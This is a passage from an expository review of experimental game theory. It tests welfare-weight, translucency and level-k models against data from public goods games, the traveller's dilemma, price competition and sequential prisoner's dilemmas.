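In groups of up to ten, r is 1, and the threshold falls from 1/2 with three players to 1/9 with ten. Capraro and Barcelo conclude that cooperation should peak at ten. They were puzzled that groups of 15 cooperated somewhat more than groups of 10, and suggested that some people may cooperate only when they expect few others to. But a player in a group of 15 doesn't know that ten others will pay. If she thinks each of the other 14 is equally likely to pay or not, r is 0.91 and her threshold is 0.09, lower than in a group of ten. With the same belief, the threshold rises to 0.16 with 20 players and 0.50 with 25. So the model predicts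 the peak at 15 for players with that belief. The slow decline in cooperation beyond 15 is harder to explain, because in a group of 100 where even a third of people pay, another payment is almost certainly wasted.

A second experiment with the same kind of game found no hump. In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) had the same Spanish volunteers play in groups of different sizes, from 40 down to 5, at two-week intervals and without learning any results until the end. Contributions beyond the tenth added nothing for some participants, and for others the limit was twenty. Among the 107 people who finished, cooperation rose with group size, and the limit made no difference. About half never cooperated and about one in eleven always did.

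Pereda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy, among them that people who play repeatedly like to be consistent, and that the high rate at 15 in the earlier experiment was a fluke. A simpler explanation is that cooperation was low, with only about a fifth of participants cooperating in their groups of 30. If a player in a group of 40 expects that rate, she thinks it about 75 per cent likely that fewer than ten others will pay. Her threshold is then 0.04, against 0.25 in a group of five, so cooperation should still be rising at 40. With a limit of twenty the threshold is 0.03, too small a difference to detect. However, everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, so the design cannot separate an effect of group size from a gradual loss of goodwill over the four months.

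### Does the rise in public goods games replicate?

Zelmer's review, which mostly covers repeated games, found that group size had a positive but modest effect on contributions. Isaac, Walker and Williams reported in 1994 that groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population for groups of 10, 40 and 100. Initial contributions were similar in all three. Larger groups pulled ahead only because their contributions declined more slowly, and the share of free riders did not change with size. With a marginal return of 0.3, the weight on total welfare above which a person should contribute falls from 0.26 in groups of 10 to 0.02 in groups of 100, so the model predicts that larger groups will contribute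 more from the first round.

*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) is the closest repetition of Barcelo and Capraro's experiment, and its results contradict theirs. In it, 820 Mechanical Turk workers each made one decision in a group of 4, 20 or 40. With the marginal return fixed at 0.4, the model's threshold for giving falls from 0.50 to 0.08 to 0.04 as the group grows, but the workers gave on average 13.6, 14.1 and 13.2 of their 20 tokens. The stakes were tiny, since all 20 tokens bought a 1 per cent chance of winning two dollars. But the model depends only on the ratio of cost to gain, and people who gave two thirds of their tokens were not treating the choice as worthless. Struwe and colleagues found a similar result when they doubled the marginal return in games that people played only once.

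Wu and colleagues also fixed the total return, so that each token contributed became 1.6 tokens for the group to share, whatever its size. The threshold rises only from 0.50 to about 0.61 as groups grow, so contributions should fall a little. Groups of 20 gave significantly less than groups of 4 (11.0 tokens), but groups of 40 did not (12.7). A second study, with 1,132 people, found the same pattern overall. But some of its conditions let group members punish each other or choose partners by reputation, and group size had no detectable effect among players who stayed anonymous.

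Players in groups of 20 also expected others to contribute less, which statistically accounted for part of their lower contributions. Such beliefs affect a translucent player but should not affect one with a fixed welfare weight. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, a translucent player cooperates if t · p · b is at least c, whatever the group size. But if people expect less cooperation in larger groups, p falls and fewer of them cooperate.

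### Varying the return and the number of players together

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play at once, to test Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that large groups fail to provide public goods because each member's contribution makes so little difference. Across all treatments, 5,160 students played ten rounds in fixed groups, with an endowment of 120 euro cents a round and marginal returns as low as 0.02. The table shows first-round contributions in the linked laboratories, ordered by threshold weight.

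| Group size | Marginal return γ | Threshold weight | First-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 39% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 32% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 26% |
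| 60 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 26% |

These results favour the welfare-weight model more than any other evidence on group size does. Contributions tend to fall as the threshold rises (rank correlation −0.74). The students gave almost the same amount in each of the three games with thresholds of about 0.83, although the groups had 20, 30 and 60 members and the marginal returns differed by a factor of three. Contrary to Olson's prediction, 100 people with a marginal return of 0.04 contributed about as much as eight people with a return of 0.25.

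But cutting the threshold from 0.83 to 0.19 raised contributions only from about a quarter of the endowment to two fifths. As in the online prisoner's dilemmas with eight sets of payoffs, much of the giving does not seem to depend on the returns. The groups also stayed together for ten rounds, so some first-round contributions may have been attempts to encourage others to give.

Weimann and colleagues explain their results differently. They measure how far the marginal return exceeds 1/N, the minimum at which contributing benefits the group, and suggest that a larger gap makes the advantage of cooperating more obvious. Most of their regressions fit best with this measure. They did not test the threshold weight, but they tested the smallest share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to come out ahead, 1/(γN), which nearly equals the threshold weight in large groups. Models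 using that share best explained individuals' first-round choices.

### Why the smallest groups may be different

The remaining evidence suggests that group size matters at a fixed total return mainly when groups are small. *Dilemma of Dilemmas* (Shank, Kashima and colleagues, 2015) compared groups of 2 and 5 over 31 rounds. When the total return stayed fixed, cooperation fell from 35 to 16 per cent in a low-return game and from 63 to 24 per cent in a higher-return game. A single weight on total welfare predicts part of this drop, because the giver's own share of the return shrinks in the larger group. The threshold weight for cooperating therefore rises, from 0.67 to 0.79 and from 0.25 to 0.53 respectively. When the marginal return stayed fixed, cooperation rose from 35 to 60 per cent in the low-return game and stayed near 60 per cent in the higher-return game.

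Shank and colleagues then simulated players who weigh their own payoff, the average payoff of the others and equality. Of the 67 combinations of weights they tried, only one reproduced the whole pattern, with 0.2 on own payoff, 0.5 on the others' average and 0.3 on equality. Someone who cares about the others' average payoff rather than their total gains nothing extra from helping 39 people instead of 3 when each receives the same amount. This fits Wu and colleagues' results but not Barcelo and Capraro's. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, the same person would value her gift a tenth as much in a group of eleven as in a pair. Real players seem to care about something between the average and the total, valuing extra recipients but less than in proportion to their number.

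Concern for the worst-off player implies a similar limit. A cooperator in the N-person prisoner's dilemma raises the lowest payoff by b in a pair, by b/10 in a group of eleven and by b/99 in a group of 100, so nearly all of the decline happens by the time the group has about ten members. Shank and colleagues describe three experiments by Toshio Yamagishi that fit this pattern, with groups of 2 to 501 people and a fixed total return. Cooperation fell with group size, but mainly among groups smaller than ten. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Barcelo and Capraro cite, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, while groups of three, four and five behaved alike.

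In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) ran a public goods game with a thousand people at once, one round a day for two weeks. They lowered the marginal return from 0.1 in groups of 100 to 0.01 in the group of 1,000, which kept the threshold weight on total welfare almost unchanged, at 0.09 for the smaller groups and 0.10 for the larger one. Average contributions in the two group sizes were indistinguishable throughout.

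## The traveller's dilemma and price competition

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the selfish choice earns a player more whatever the others do. In the traveller's dilemma and price competition, a selfish player has to predict the others' choices, because the best claim or price is usually just below theirs. Reaching the Nash equilibrium takes many steps of this undercutting, and many people stop after the first few.

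### Undercutting all the way down

The economist Kaushik Basu published the traveller's dilemma in 1994. An airline damages two travellers' identical luggage and asks each of them to claim compensation, say a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, it takes the lower claim as the true value and pays the lower claimant that amount plus a bonus k, and the other that amount minus k. With k = 5 and claims of 250 and 300, the travellers receive 255 and 245.

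If both claim 300, either can get 304 by claiming 299 instead. Claiming 299 pays more than 300 if the other traveller claims 299 or 300, and the same otherwise, so no selfish traveller should claim 300. If both realise this, neither should claim more than 299, and 298 then beats 299 for the same reason. After 120 such steps, only 180 remains. The argument works for any bonus above one cent, and Veconlab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* notes that the predicted claim does not depend on the size of the bonus.

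Claiming the minimum is not a dominant strategy, though. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* uses claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus of 2. A claim of 2 is the best response only to a claim of 2 or 3. Against a claim of 100, a claim of 2 earns 4, while a claim of 99 earns 101.

Bertrand price competition has the same structure. Each of N firms chooses a whole-number price between a floor L and a ceiling H. The firm with the lowest price makes the sale and earns that price, the others earn nothing, and firms that tie for the lowest price share the sale. If two firms both charge 100, each earns 50, but either could earn 99 by charging 99, and this undercutting continues until prices reach the floor.

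### What people claim and charge

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play the traveller's dilemma once, with claims from 180 to 300. With a bonus of 180, about 80 per cent chose the Nash equilibrium claim of 180. With a bonus of 5, about 80 per cent claimed 290 or more, but the average was 280 because some people claimed much less. Capraro gives the average as 295, which fits the high claimers better than the whole group. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt had found a similar pattern in 1999, with claims far from the equilibrium when the bonus was low and close to it when the bonus was high.

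Knowing game theory does not lead people to the equilibrium either. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve asked game theorists to play the version with claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus of 2. Capraro reports 45 of their claims, of which 38 were between 90 and 100 and 28 were 97 or more.

In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) had students compete by choosing prices from 2 to 100. In each main session, twelve students played ten rounds in randomly formed markets of two, three or four firms, and saw everybody's prices on a blackboard after each round. In two further sessions, the experimenters drew pairs from 24 students to check whether reputation within a small group mattered.

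| Firms per market | Session | Average price, round 1 | Average winning price, round 1 | Average price, round 10 | Average winning price, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | 33.5 | 29.7 | 49.6 | 37.8 |
| 2 | second | 41.8 | 23.0 | 49.3 | 36.0 |
| 3 | first | 26.4 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | second | 30.1 | 16.5 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | first | 33.1 | 24.0 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | second | 30.8 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 2.4 |
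| 2 (from 24 students) | first | 20.8 | 10.4 | 37.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 (from 24 students) | second | 13.1 | 7.4 | 44.1 | 24.3 |

By the tenth round, winning prices had nearly reached the floor with three or four firms but stayed far above it with two. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, several other experiments on price competition also found that two firms compete less than larger groups do.

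The first round is closest to a one-shot game, and it gives little evidence that the number of firms matters. Dufwenberg and Gneezy could not distinguish the first-round prices in any two of the six main sessions. Winning prices were somewhat lower with more firms, but the lowest of four prices will usually be below the lowest of two even if everyone chooses in the same way. In the two sessions whose prices the article lists in full, only one student in 24 cooperated in the strict sense of charging 100 in the first round.

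### The welfare weight needed to resist undercutting

The bonus in the traveller's dilemma only moves money from one player to the other, so the total is always twice the lower claim. If both players claim 300 and one drops to 299, the total falls by just 2 cents. The player who drops gains k − 1 and the other loses k + 1. A player therefore stays at 300 if her welfare weight is at least

(k − 1)/(k + 1).

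The selfishness level that Apt and Schäfer derive for this game, (k − 1)/2, converts to the same threshold. The threshold is 1/3 for a bonus of 2, 2/3 for a bonus of 5 and 0.99 for a bonus of 180. A player who undercuts by more than one cent gains less, and the other player loses more, so someone who resists undercutting by one cent also resists every larger undercut.

The calculation is the same at any other common claim, because the level of the claim cancels out. Raising one's claim alone does not help either, since the player loses k, the other player gains k and the total stays the same. At or above the threshold, every equal pair of claims is an equilibrium, including the one where both claim 180. Concern for the total allows high claims, but it does not explain why people choose them over low ones.

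Below the threshold, a welfare weight still has some effect. A player's payoff plus α times the other's equals (1 + α) times the lower claim, plus or minus (1 − α)k. She therefore makes the same choices as a selfish player whose bonus is

k(1 − α)/(1 + α).

A weight of 1/3 on total welfare halves the bonus, and a weight of 2/3 reduces a bonus of 5 to 1, so undercutting by a cent gains nothing.

In price competition, a firm that drops from the common price H to H − 1 gains H − 1 − H/N, and its rivals lose H(N − 1)/N between them. The threshold is

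1 − N/(H(N − 1)).

With a top price of 100, the threshold is 0.980 for two firms, 0.985 for three and 0.987 for four. It is lower at lower common prices, so firms that would not undercut at 100 would not undercut at any lower common price either, and every set of equal prices is again an equilibrium. Moderate concern for total welfare achieves little, since with a weight of 1/2 two firms could sustain a common price of at most 4.

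These thresholds depend on how finely players can undercut. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025), players claimed from 4 to 8 in steps of 0.5, with a bonus of 1. Undercutting by one step raised a player's payoff by 0.5 and lowered the other player's by 1.5, so the threshold was 1/3. If players could undercut by arbitrarily small amounts, the threshold would approach 1 in both games.

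In the traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 5, players resist undercutting if they put a weight above 2/3 on total welfare. Many prisoner's dilemmas require far less concern for others, with a threshold of 1/3 or lower when the benefit of cooperating is at least three times the cost. Only about 40 per cent of Bruhin and colleagues' Zurich students had a weight above 2/3, and only towards someone poorer than themselves. Yet about twice that share of Goeree and Holt's players claimed 290 or more at a bonus of 5.

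Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, provide a more direct test by changing each player's bonus separately. If the other player's bonus and penalty rise, undercutting hurts them more, and the threshold, (own bonus − 1)/(other's bonus + 1), falls. Players who care about the total should then be more willing to make high claims. Instead, players whose own bonus was low claimed significantly less when the other player's bonus was higher. They seem to have expected more undercutting and lowered their own claims in response. Someone with a fixed welfare weight might do the same if her beliefs changed enough, but concern for the other player's losses cannot be the main reason claims fell.

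### What high claims cost a selfish player

Players can make high claims without any concern for others if they expect the other player to claim a high amount. Suppose a selfish player thinks the other's claim is equally likely to be any whole number from 290 to 300. The table gives her expected earnings in cents.

| Her claim | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 290.5 | 131.4 |
| 290 | 294.5 | 453.6 |
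| 289 | 294.0 | 469.0 |
| 180 | 185.0 | 360.0 |
| Loss from claiming 300 instead of the best claim | 4.1 | 337.6 |

At a bonus of 5, claiming 300 costs her about 4 cents compared with her best claim, while the Nash claim costs her almost 110. At a bonus of 180, claiming 300 costs her more than three dollars. Quantal response equilibrium, in which costlier mistakes are rarer, therefore predicts the pattern that Goeree and Holt found. If λ, the sensitivity to money, is 0.1 with payoffs counted in cents, she claims 300 about two thirds as often as her best claim at the low bonus, and practically never at the high one. Beliefs reinforce the difference, because players make fewer high claims at a bonus of 180 and so expect lower claims from each other.

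People may also follow the chain of undercutting for only a few steps. In *limited-depth* or *level-k* reasoning, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other player, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. (The k in this name is the number of reasoning steps, not the bonus.) If level-0 players pick any claim from 180 to 300 at random, a selfish level-1 player gains from raising her claim by a cent as long as the number of possible claims above it is more than twice the bonus. At a bonus of 5, she claims 290 or 291, and each further level claims about a cent less, so it takes more than a hundred levels to reach 180. At a bonus of 180, she claims 180 because no claim has 360 others above it. One step of selfish reasoning therefore accounts for what most players did at both bonuses.

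This explanation depends on what level-0 players do. If they always claimed 300, a level-1 player would claim 299 at both bonuses, which is badly wrong when the bonus is 180. The second chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), co-written with David Freeman, investigates what level-0 players do by varying the lowest claim, the highest claim and the bonus without telling players any results. The players differed in how far they reasoned.

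The game theorists surely knew the argument for claiming 2, but they had good reason not to act on it. Against someone equally likely to claim 97, 98, 99 or 100, a claim of 2 earns 4, a claim of 100 earns 97 and the best claim, 97, earns 98.5. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) uses a solution concept that lets players choose any of their top few responses. If they accept their second-best response, high claims become possible in this version of the game, but so do other outcomes. Like the welfare-weight model, this approach still needs a theory to select among the possible outcomes.

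In price competition, Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that occasional deviations from the equilibrium matter more when there are fewer firms. Suppose each rival charges 100 with a small probability and 2 otherwise. A selfish firm that charges 99 makes a sale only if all its rivals charge 100. Charging 99 therefore earns more than charging 2 only if that probability is above about 1 per cent with one rival, 9 per cent with two and 18 per cent with three. A few people who set high prices can disrupt the equilibrium in pairs but not in larger markets, which matches the results of the later rounds.

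### Cooperative equilibrium and translucency

Capraro's players compare the gain from leaving the coalition with the risk. If both travellers plan to claim 300, the gain from claiming 299 is k − 1. The risk is k + 2, which is the loss if the other traveller has gone down to 298. The probability of leaving is (k − 1)/(2k + 1), or 4/11 at a bonus of 5, which is well below the welfare-weight threshold of 2/3. A player who stays while the other leaves may get only 300 − 2k, so the forecast is

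300 − 2k(k − 1)/(2k + 1).

At a bonus of 5, the forecast is 296.4, and the cooperative equilibrium mixes claims of 296 and 297. At a bonus of 180, the forecast is 121.5, less than the sure 180 from the Nash equilibrium, so the players claim 180. In the game theorists' version, the forecast is 99.2. The model matches the typical choice in all three cases without any free parameter, its best result in any of the social dilemmas. But selfish level-1 players, who form no coalitions, come about as close to the typical choice at bonuses of 5 and 180.

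A translucent player claims 300 because she fears that the other player will detect a switch to a lower claim and claim 180. Capraro and Halpern assume that she expects the other to claim either 300 or 180. For her to claim 300 instead of 299, her believed chance of detection must be at least

t ≥ (k − 1)/(H − L − 1 + 2k),

which is 0.03 at a bonus of 5 and 0.37 at a bonus of 180. She must also prefer claiming 300 to claiming 180, which requires p(H − L + tk) ≥ k. At a bonus of 5, a 4 per cent chance that the other player cooperates is enough. At a bonus of 180, she needs to be 86 per cent sure, even if t is 0.5.

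Capraro and Halpern print a different condition for small t, which would allow a player with t = 0 to claim 300. This can't be right, because 299 is then at least as good as 300 against every claim. Their remark that cooperation in these two games does not require translucency holds for claims near the top, but not for the top claim, which is what they define as cooperation.

Ghosh and Halpern also predict the effect of the bonus. Their players accept any choice whose payoff is close enough to the best one. If the other player claims 300, a player who also claims 300 earns k − 1 cents less than by claiming 299, where k is the bonus. Accepting the claim of 300 therefore requires a tolerance of 4 cents at the low bonus and 179 cents at the high one.

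The table shows what each model requires for a player to claim 300. Inequity aversion does poorly because undercutting gains the player k − 1 and puts them 2k ahead. The minimum dislike of being ahead, g, needed to claim 300 therefore stays near one half however large the bonus k is.

| Model | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare weight alone | α ≥ 0.67 | α ≥ 0.99 |
| Total and worst-off player, δ = 1/2 | λ ≥ 0.50 | λ ≥ 0.66 |
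| Inequity aversion | g ≥ 0.40 | g ≥ 0.50 |
| Translucency | t ≥ 0.03, p ≥ 0.04 | t ≥ 0.37, p ≥ 0.86 if t = 0.5 |
| Cooperative equilibrium | claims 296 or 297 | claims 180 |
| Selfish level-1 player | claims 290 or 291 | claims 180 |
| Observed | about 80% claim 290 or more | about 80% claim 180 |

### More firms and a higher price floor

The same models make different predictions about the effect of the number of firms. The first five rows of the next table show what a player needs in order to charge 100. The sixth applies Capraro's steps to price competition and gives the lowest common price that meets the forecast. The last two rows give averages from Dufwenberg and Gneezy's main sessions.

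| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare weight α | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Total and worst-off player, λ with δ = 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Inequity aversion g | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Translucency: chance of detection t | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Translucency: chance p that each rival cooperates | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Cooperative equilibrium: common price | 51 | 12 | 2 |
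| Winning price, round 1 | 26 | 19 | 15 |
| Winning price, round 10 | 37 | 4 | 2 |

The threshold weight on total welfare hardly changes with the number of firms, because undercutting always reduces the total by 1. If firms also care about the worst-off firm, the threshold rises with the number of firms, because undercutting takes 50 from the loser in a market of two but only 25 from each loser in a market of four. The cooperative equilibrium predicts the ranking of the tenth-round prices and comes fairly close to their values. Its first-round predictions are much worse, even though it is a theory of one-shot games.

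Translucency does not clearly predict that cooperation falls as the number of firms rises. With more firms, more rivals might detect a price cut, so the t needed for cooperation falls, but the p needed rises. A player with t = 0.45 and p = 0.8 would undercut in a pair but charge 100 in a market of three. Capraro and Halpern are right that any player with p below 1 stops cooperating once there are enough firms, but between two and four firms the result depends on how t and p vary across people. Ghosh and Halpern's model has a similar problem. They show that it predicts less cooperation as the number of firms rises from two to four if players think each rival is more than 70 per cent likely to cooperate, but few of Dufwenberg and Gneezy's students can have thought that.

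Capraro and Halpern also cite a 2007 experiment by Dufwenberg, Gneezy, Goeree and Nagel in which a higher price floor led to less cooperation. The pure self-interest model predicts that everyone charges the floor, so a higher floor will raise prices. The welfare-weight threshold does not depend on the floor. In the cooperative equilibrium, the floor matters only if sharing the sale at that price earns more than the forecast, which requires a floor above 50 when there are two firms.

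A higher floor makes the safe choice more attractive to a translucent player. With two players, raising the floor from 2 to 10 raises the minimum p from 0.02 to 0.11, so only people who think cooperation very unlikely would change their behaviour. A higher floor has the same effect on selfish firms that allow for others' mistakes. Suppose a rival usually charges the floor but sometimes charges 100. With a floor of 2, charging 99 is more profitable than charging the floor if the rival charges 100 more than 1 per cent of the time. With a floor of 10, the rival must do so more than 5 per cent of the time.

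Capraro and Halpern predict that high claims become more common as the gap between the lowest and highest possible claims widens, and that firms cooperate more when the top price rises and the floor stays fixed. They believed nobody had tested either prediction. Testing them would help to separate translucency from concern for total welfare, because the range of claims does not affect the welfare-weight threshold in the traveller's dilemma, while in price competition a higher top price raises the threshold, which should make cooperation rarer.

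## Second movers and repeated play

In the games so far, players choose without knowing what the others have done, so it is hard to separate what they want from what they expect others to do. If an experimenter tells a player the other's move before she chooses, she no longer has to guess, and the welfare-weight model makes a precise prediction.

In the cost-benefit prisoner's dilemma, a player with weight α gains αb − c in utility by cooperating, whether the other player has cooperated or defected. Her expected gain is therefore also αb − c when she doesn't know the other player's move. The threshold for α is c/b in all three conditions, so the cooperation rate should be the same.

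With general payoffs, the threshold against a cooperator can differ from the threshold against a defector, and the threshold for a player who doesn't know the other's move lies between them. A player cooperates in every condition if their weight is above both thresholds and defects in every condition if it is below both. The cooperation rate among players who don't know the other's move must therefore lie between the rate among players who know the other cooperated and the rate among those who know the other defected.

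### Cooperating only when the other's move is unknown

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how players choose when they know the opponent's move in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some games they learned that they were in a "bonus group", whose members found out the opponent's move before choosing. Moreira and Wichert list the results in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (2016), alongside those of later experiments by Li and Taplin, by Busemeyer and colleagues, and by Hristova and Grinberg. The table converts these defection rates into cooperation rates.

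| Experiment | Other had cooperated | Other had defected | Other's move unknown | Sum of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 16% | 3% | 37% | 19% |
| Li and Taplin | 23% | 18% | 28% | 41% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 16% | 9% | 34% | 25% |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 7% | 3% | 12% | 10% |

In all four experiments, people cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's move. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 37 per cent cooperated when they didn't know the move, compared with an average of about 10 per cent when they did. No distribution of fixed welfare weights can produce this pattern.

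Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) show in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* that such results don't imply that individuals contradict themselves, although many researchers have concluded that they do. Suppose half the players would cooperate only with a known cooperator and the other half only with a known defector. Both groups might reasonably cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice. The cooperation rate would then be 50 per cent with a known cooperator, 50 per cent with a known defector and 100 per cent without information. A contradiction is certain only if the rate without information exceeds the sum of the other two, because then some people must cooperate without information although they would defect in either known case. These people violate the *sure-thing principle*, under which anyone who would make the same choice whatever they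 learned should also make it before learning anything.

Shafir and Tversky's results fail this test by 18 percentage points, those of Busemeyer and colleagues by 9, and Hristova and Grinberg's by only 2, which could be chance. Li and Taplin's results pass. The abstract of *Thinking through uncertainty* attributes the pattern to a failure to think through each possibility separately. A translucent player would also behave this way, because once the other player has moved, revealing her intentions can no longer affect the other's choice. Either way, a good part of the cooperation in these experiments disappeared when players knew the other's move, although knowing it should not remove a concern for the other's money.

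### Returning cooperation

In other experiments, people cooperate much more with those who have already cooperated. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked players in a one-shot public goods game how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might contribute. In the welfare-weight model, this schedule is flat, because the cost and benefit of giving a cent don't depend on what the others put in. About a third of the players did have a flat schedule, giving nothing whatever the others gave. Half gave more when the others gave more, which economists call *conditional cooperation*.

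Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) used a similar method to compare theories in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*. In their game, one player moves first, and the other sees the move and replies. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 50, 30, 10 and 5, and ten units were worth 3 Swiss francs. Each of 96 students in Zurich chose a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, and then estimated how likely others were to cooperate in reply to each move. A die roll determined which role counted for payment.

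A second mover with a fixed welfare weight returns cooperation if α is at least 20/25, or 4/5, and cooperates with a defector if α is at least 5/40, or 1/8. Anyone who cares enough about the other player's money to return cooperation would therefore also cooperate with a defector.

| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Players | Welfare weight that fits | Cooperated as first mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
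| Defect | Defect | 45 | up to 1/8 | 29% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 36 | none | 92% |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | at least 4/5 | 78% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 1/8 to 4/5 | 17% |

More than a third of the students cooperated conditionally, the one pair of replies the model rules out, and only six made the pair it predicts for everyone with a moderate weight. If the payoffs had made fear exceed greed, conditional cooperation would have been compatible with a fixed weight, and this failure would not have shown.

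The first moves are weaker evidence about preferences, because cooperating first can raise a player's own expected payoff. Of all the students, 47 per cent returned cooperation and 16 per cent cooperated with a defector, so a first mover could expect about 16.7 units from cooperating and about 16.3 from defecting. The 29 per cent of unconditional defectors who cooperated first may only have been trying to earn more.

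### How many players each theory fits

Miettinen and colleagues used the students' stated beliefs to test six utility functions. They divided the students into eight groups by their three choices and allowed each group its own parameter values. They counted a student as fitting a utility function if her replies and first move maximised it, given her beliefs. The altruism model in the table is the welfare-weight model.

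| Model | Free parameters | Players fitted, out of 96 | Fitted with four groups | Fit minus permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 27 | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism (fixed welfare weight) | 1 | 42 | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 58 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Different weights when ahead and behind | 2 | 79 | 76% | 0.26 |
| The same, with reciprocity | 3 | 80 | 76% | 0.26 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 80 | 70% | 0.33 |

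A theory that permits almost anything scores well on the raw counts. In the last two columns, the researchers therefore grouped students only by their replies and subtracted from each theory's success rate the share of possible beliefs and choices it allows. By this measure, the fixed welfare weight is barely better than a theory that makes no prediction. It does worse than self-interest because it fits more students only by permitting many more choices.

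*Homo moralis*, who asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, ranks first on that measure. For a player who might be drawn for either role, "acting as she does" means using the same plan for both roles. Cooperating first, returning cooperation and punishing defection is a good plan if both players follow it, and a player with strong enough Kantian morality prefers it whatever she expects the other to do. But the theory can explain these students' behaviour only if their degree of morality κ is at least 4/5, which is very high.

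The ranking changes with the method. In a statistical comparison of the same four groups that allows for mistakes and penalises extra parameters, the model with different weights when ahead and behind ranks first and *homo moralis* fourth. The model with a fixed weight ranks last, below self-interest. The data are also limited, since each student played one game once.

Cooperators in simultaneous games expect more cooperation than defectors do, and the stated beliefs help explain why. Students who returned cooperation believed that 67 per cent of others would too, while unconditional defectors believed that 35 per cent would. When Miettinen and colleagues modelled each belief as a weighted sum, the true rate had a weight of 0.53, the student's own behaviour 0.27, and a tendency to expect outcomes the student would like 0.19. Cooperators may therefore expect more cooperation partly because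 people assume that others are like themselves.

### Two weights that respond to payoffs in the same way

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, collected much more data from each person. At Tilburg University, 136 people made choices in both roles of 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. In the trust games, the first player can leave both players with a modest sum or let the second player either share a larger one or keep most of it. In the ultimatum games, the second player can reject an unequal division at a cost to both.

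The next table lists the welfare-weight threshold for each of the six prisoner's dilemmas and the share of people who cooperated in reply. In the first game, a defector and a cooperator together earn more than two cooperators, so nobody with a weight below 1 should return cooperation.

| T, R, P, S | Threshold after cooperation | Cooperated after cooperation | Threshold after defection | Cooperated after defection |
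|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | above 1 | 15% | 0.07 | 10% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.78 | 20% | 0.14 | 6% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.45 | 31% | 0.23 | 3% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.33 | 29% | 0.09 | 13% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.23 | 40% | 0.33 | 1% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.09 | 50% | 0.20 | 4% |

Among replies to cooperation, more people cooperated as the threshold fell, with one small exception. The same is true of replies to defection. So people weigh what they lose by cooperating against what the other player gains, as in the model, but they put far less weight on a defector's gain. When the threshold was 0.09, half the participants cooperated with a cooperator and only 13 per cent with a defector, so no single distribution of weights can fit both sets of replies.

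The gap could arise because players give less weight to someone richer than themselves, or to someone who has behaved badly, as subjects did in Charness and Rabin's experiments. The prisoner's dilemma cannot separate these explanations, because a player who defects on a cooperator always ends up richer than the cooperator.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated both effects, together with Kantian morality, across all 18 games. Their main model has three parameters: a dislike of being behind (e), a dislike of being ahead (g), and Kantian morality (κ). It covers the 112 people whose estimates were not extreme. Treating everyone as one average person gives e = 0.16, g = 0.24 and κ = 0.10. Sorting people statistically into two groups gives 62 per cent who dislike inequality in both directions (e = 0.12, g = 0.35) and 38 per cent who dislike only being behind (e = 0.18, g = 0), with κ = 0.10 in both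 groups.

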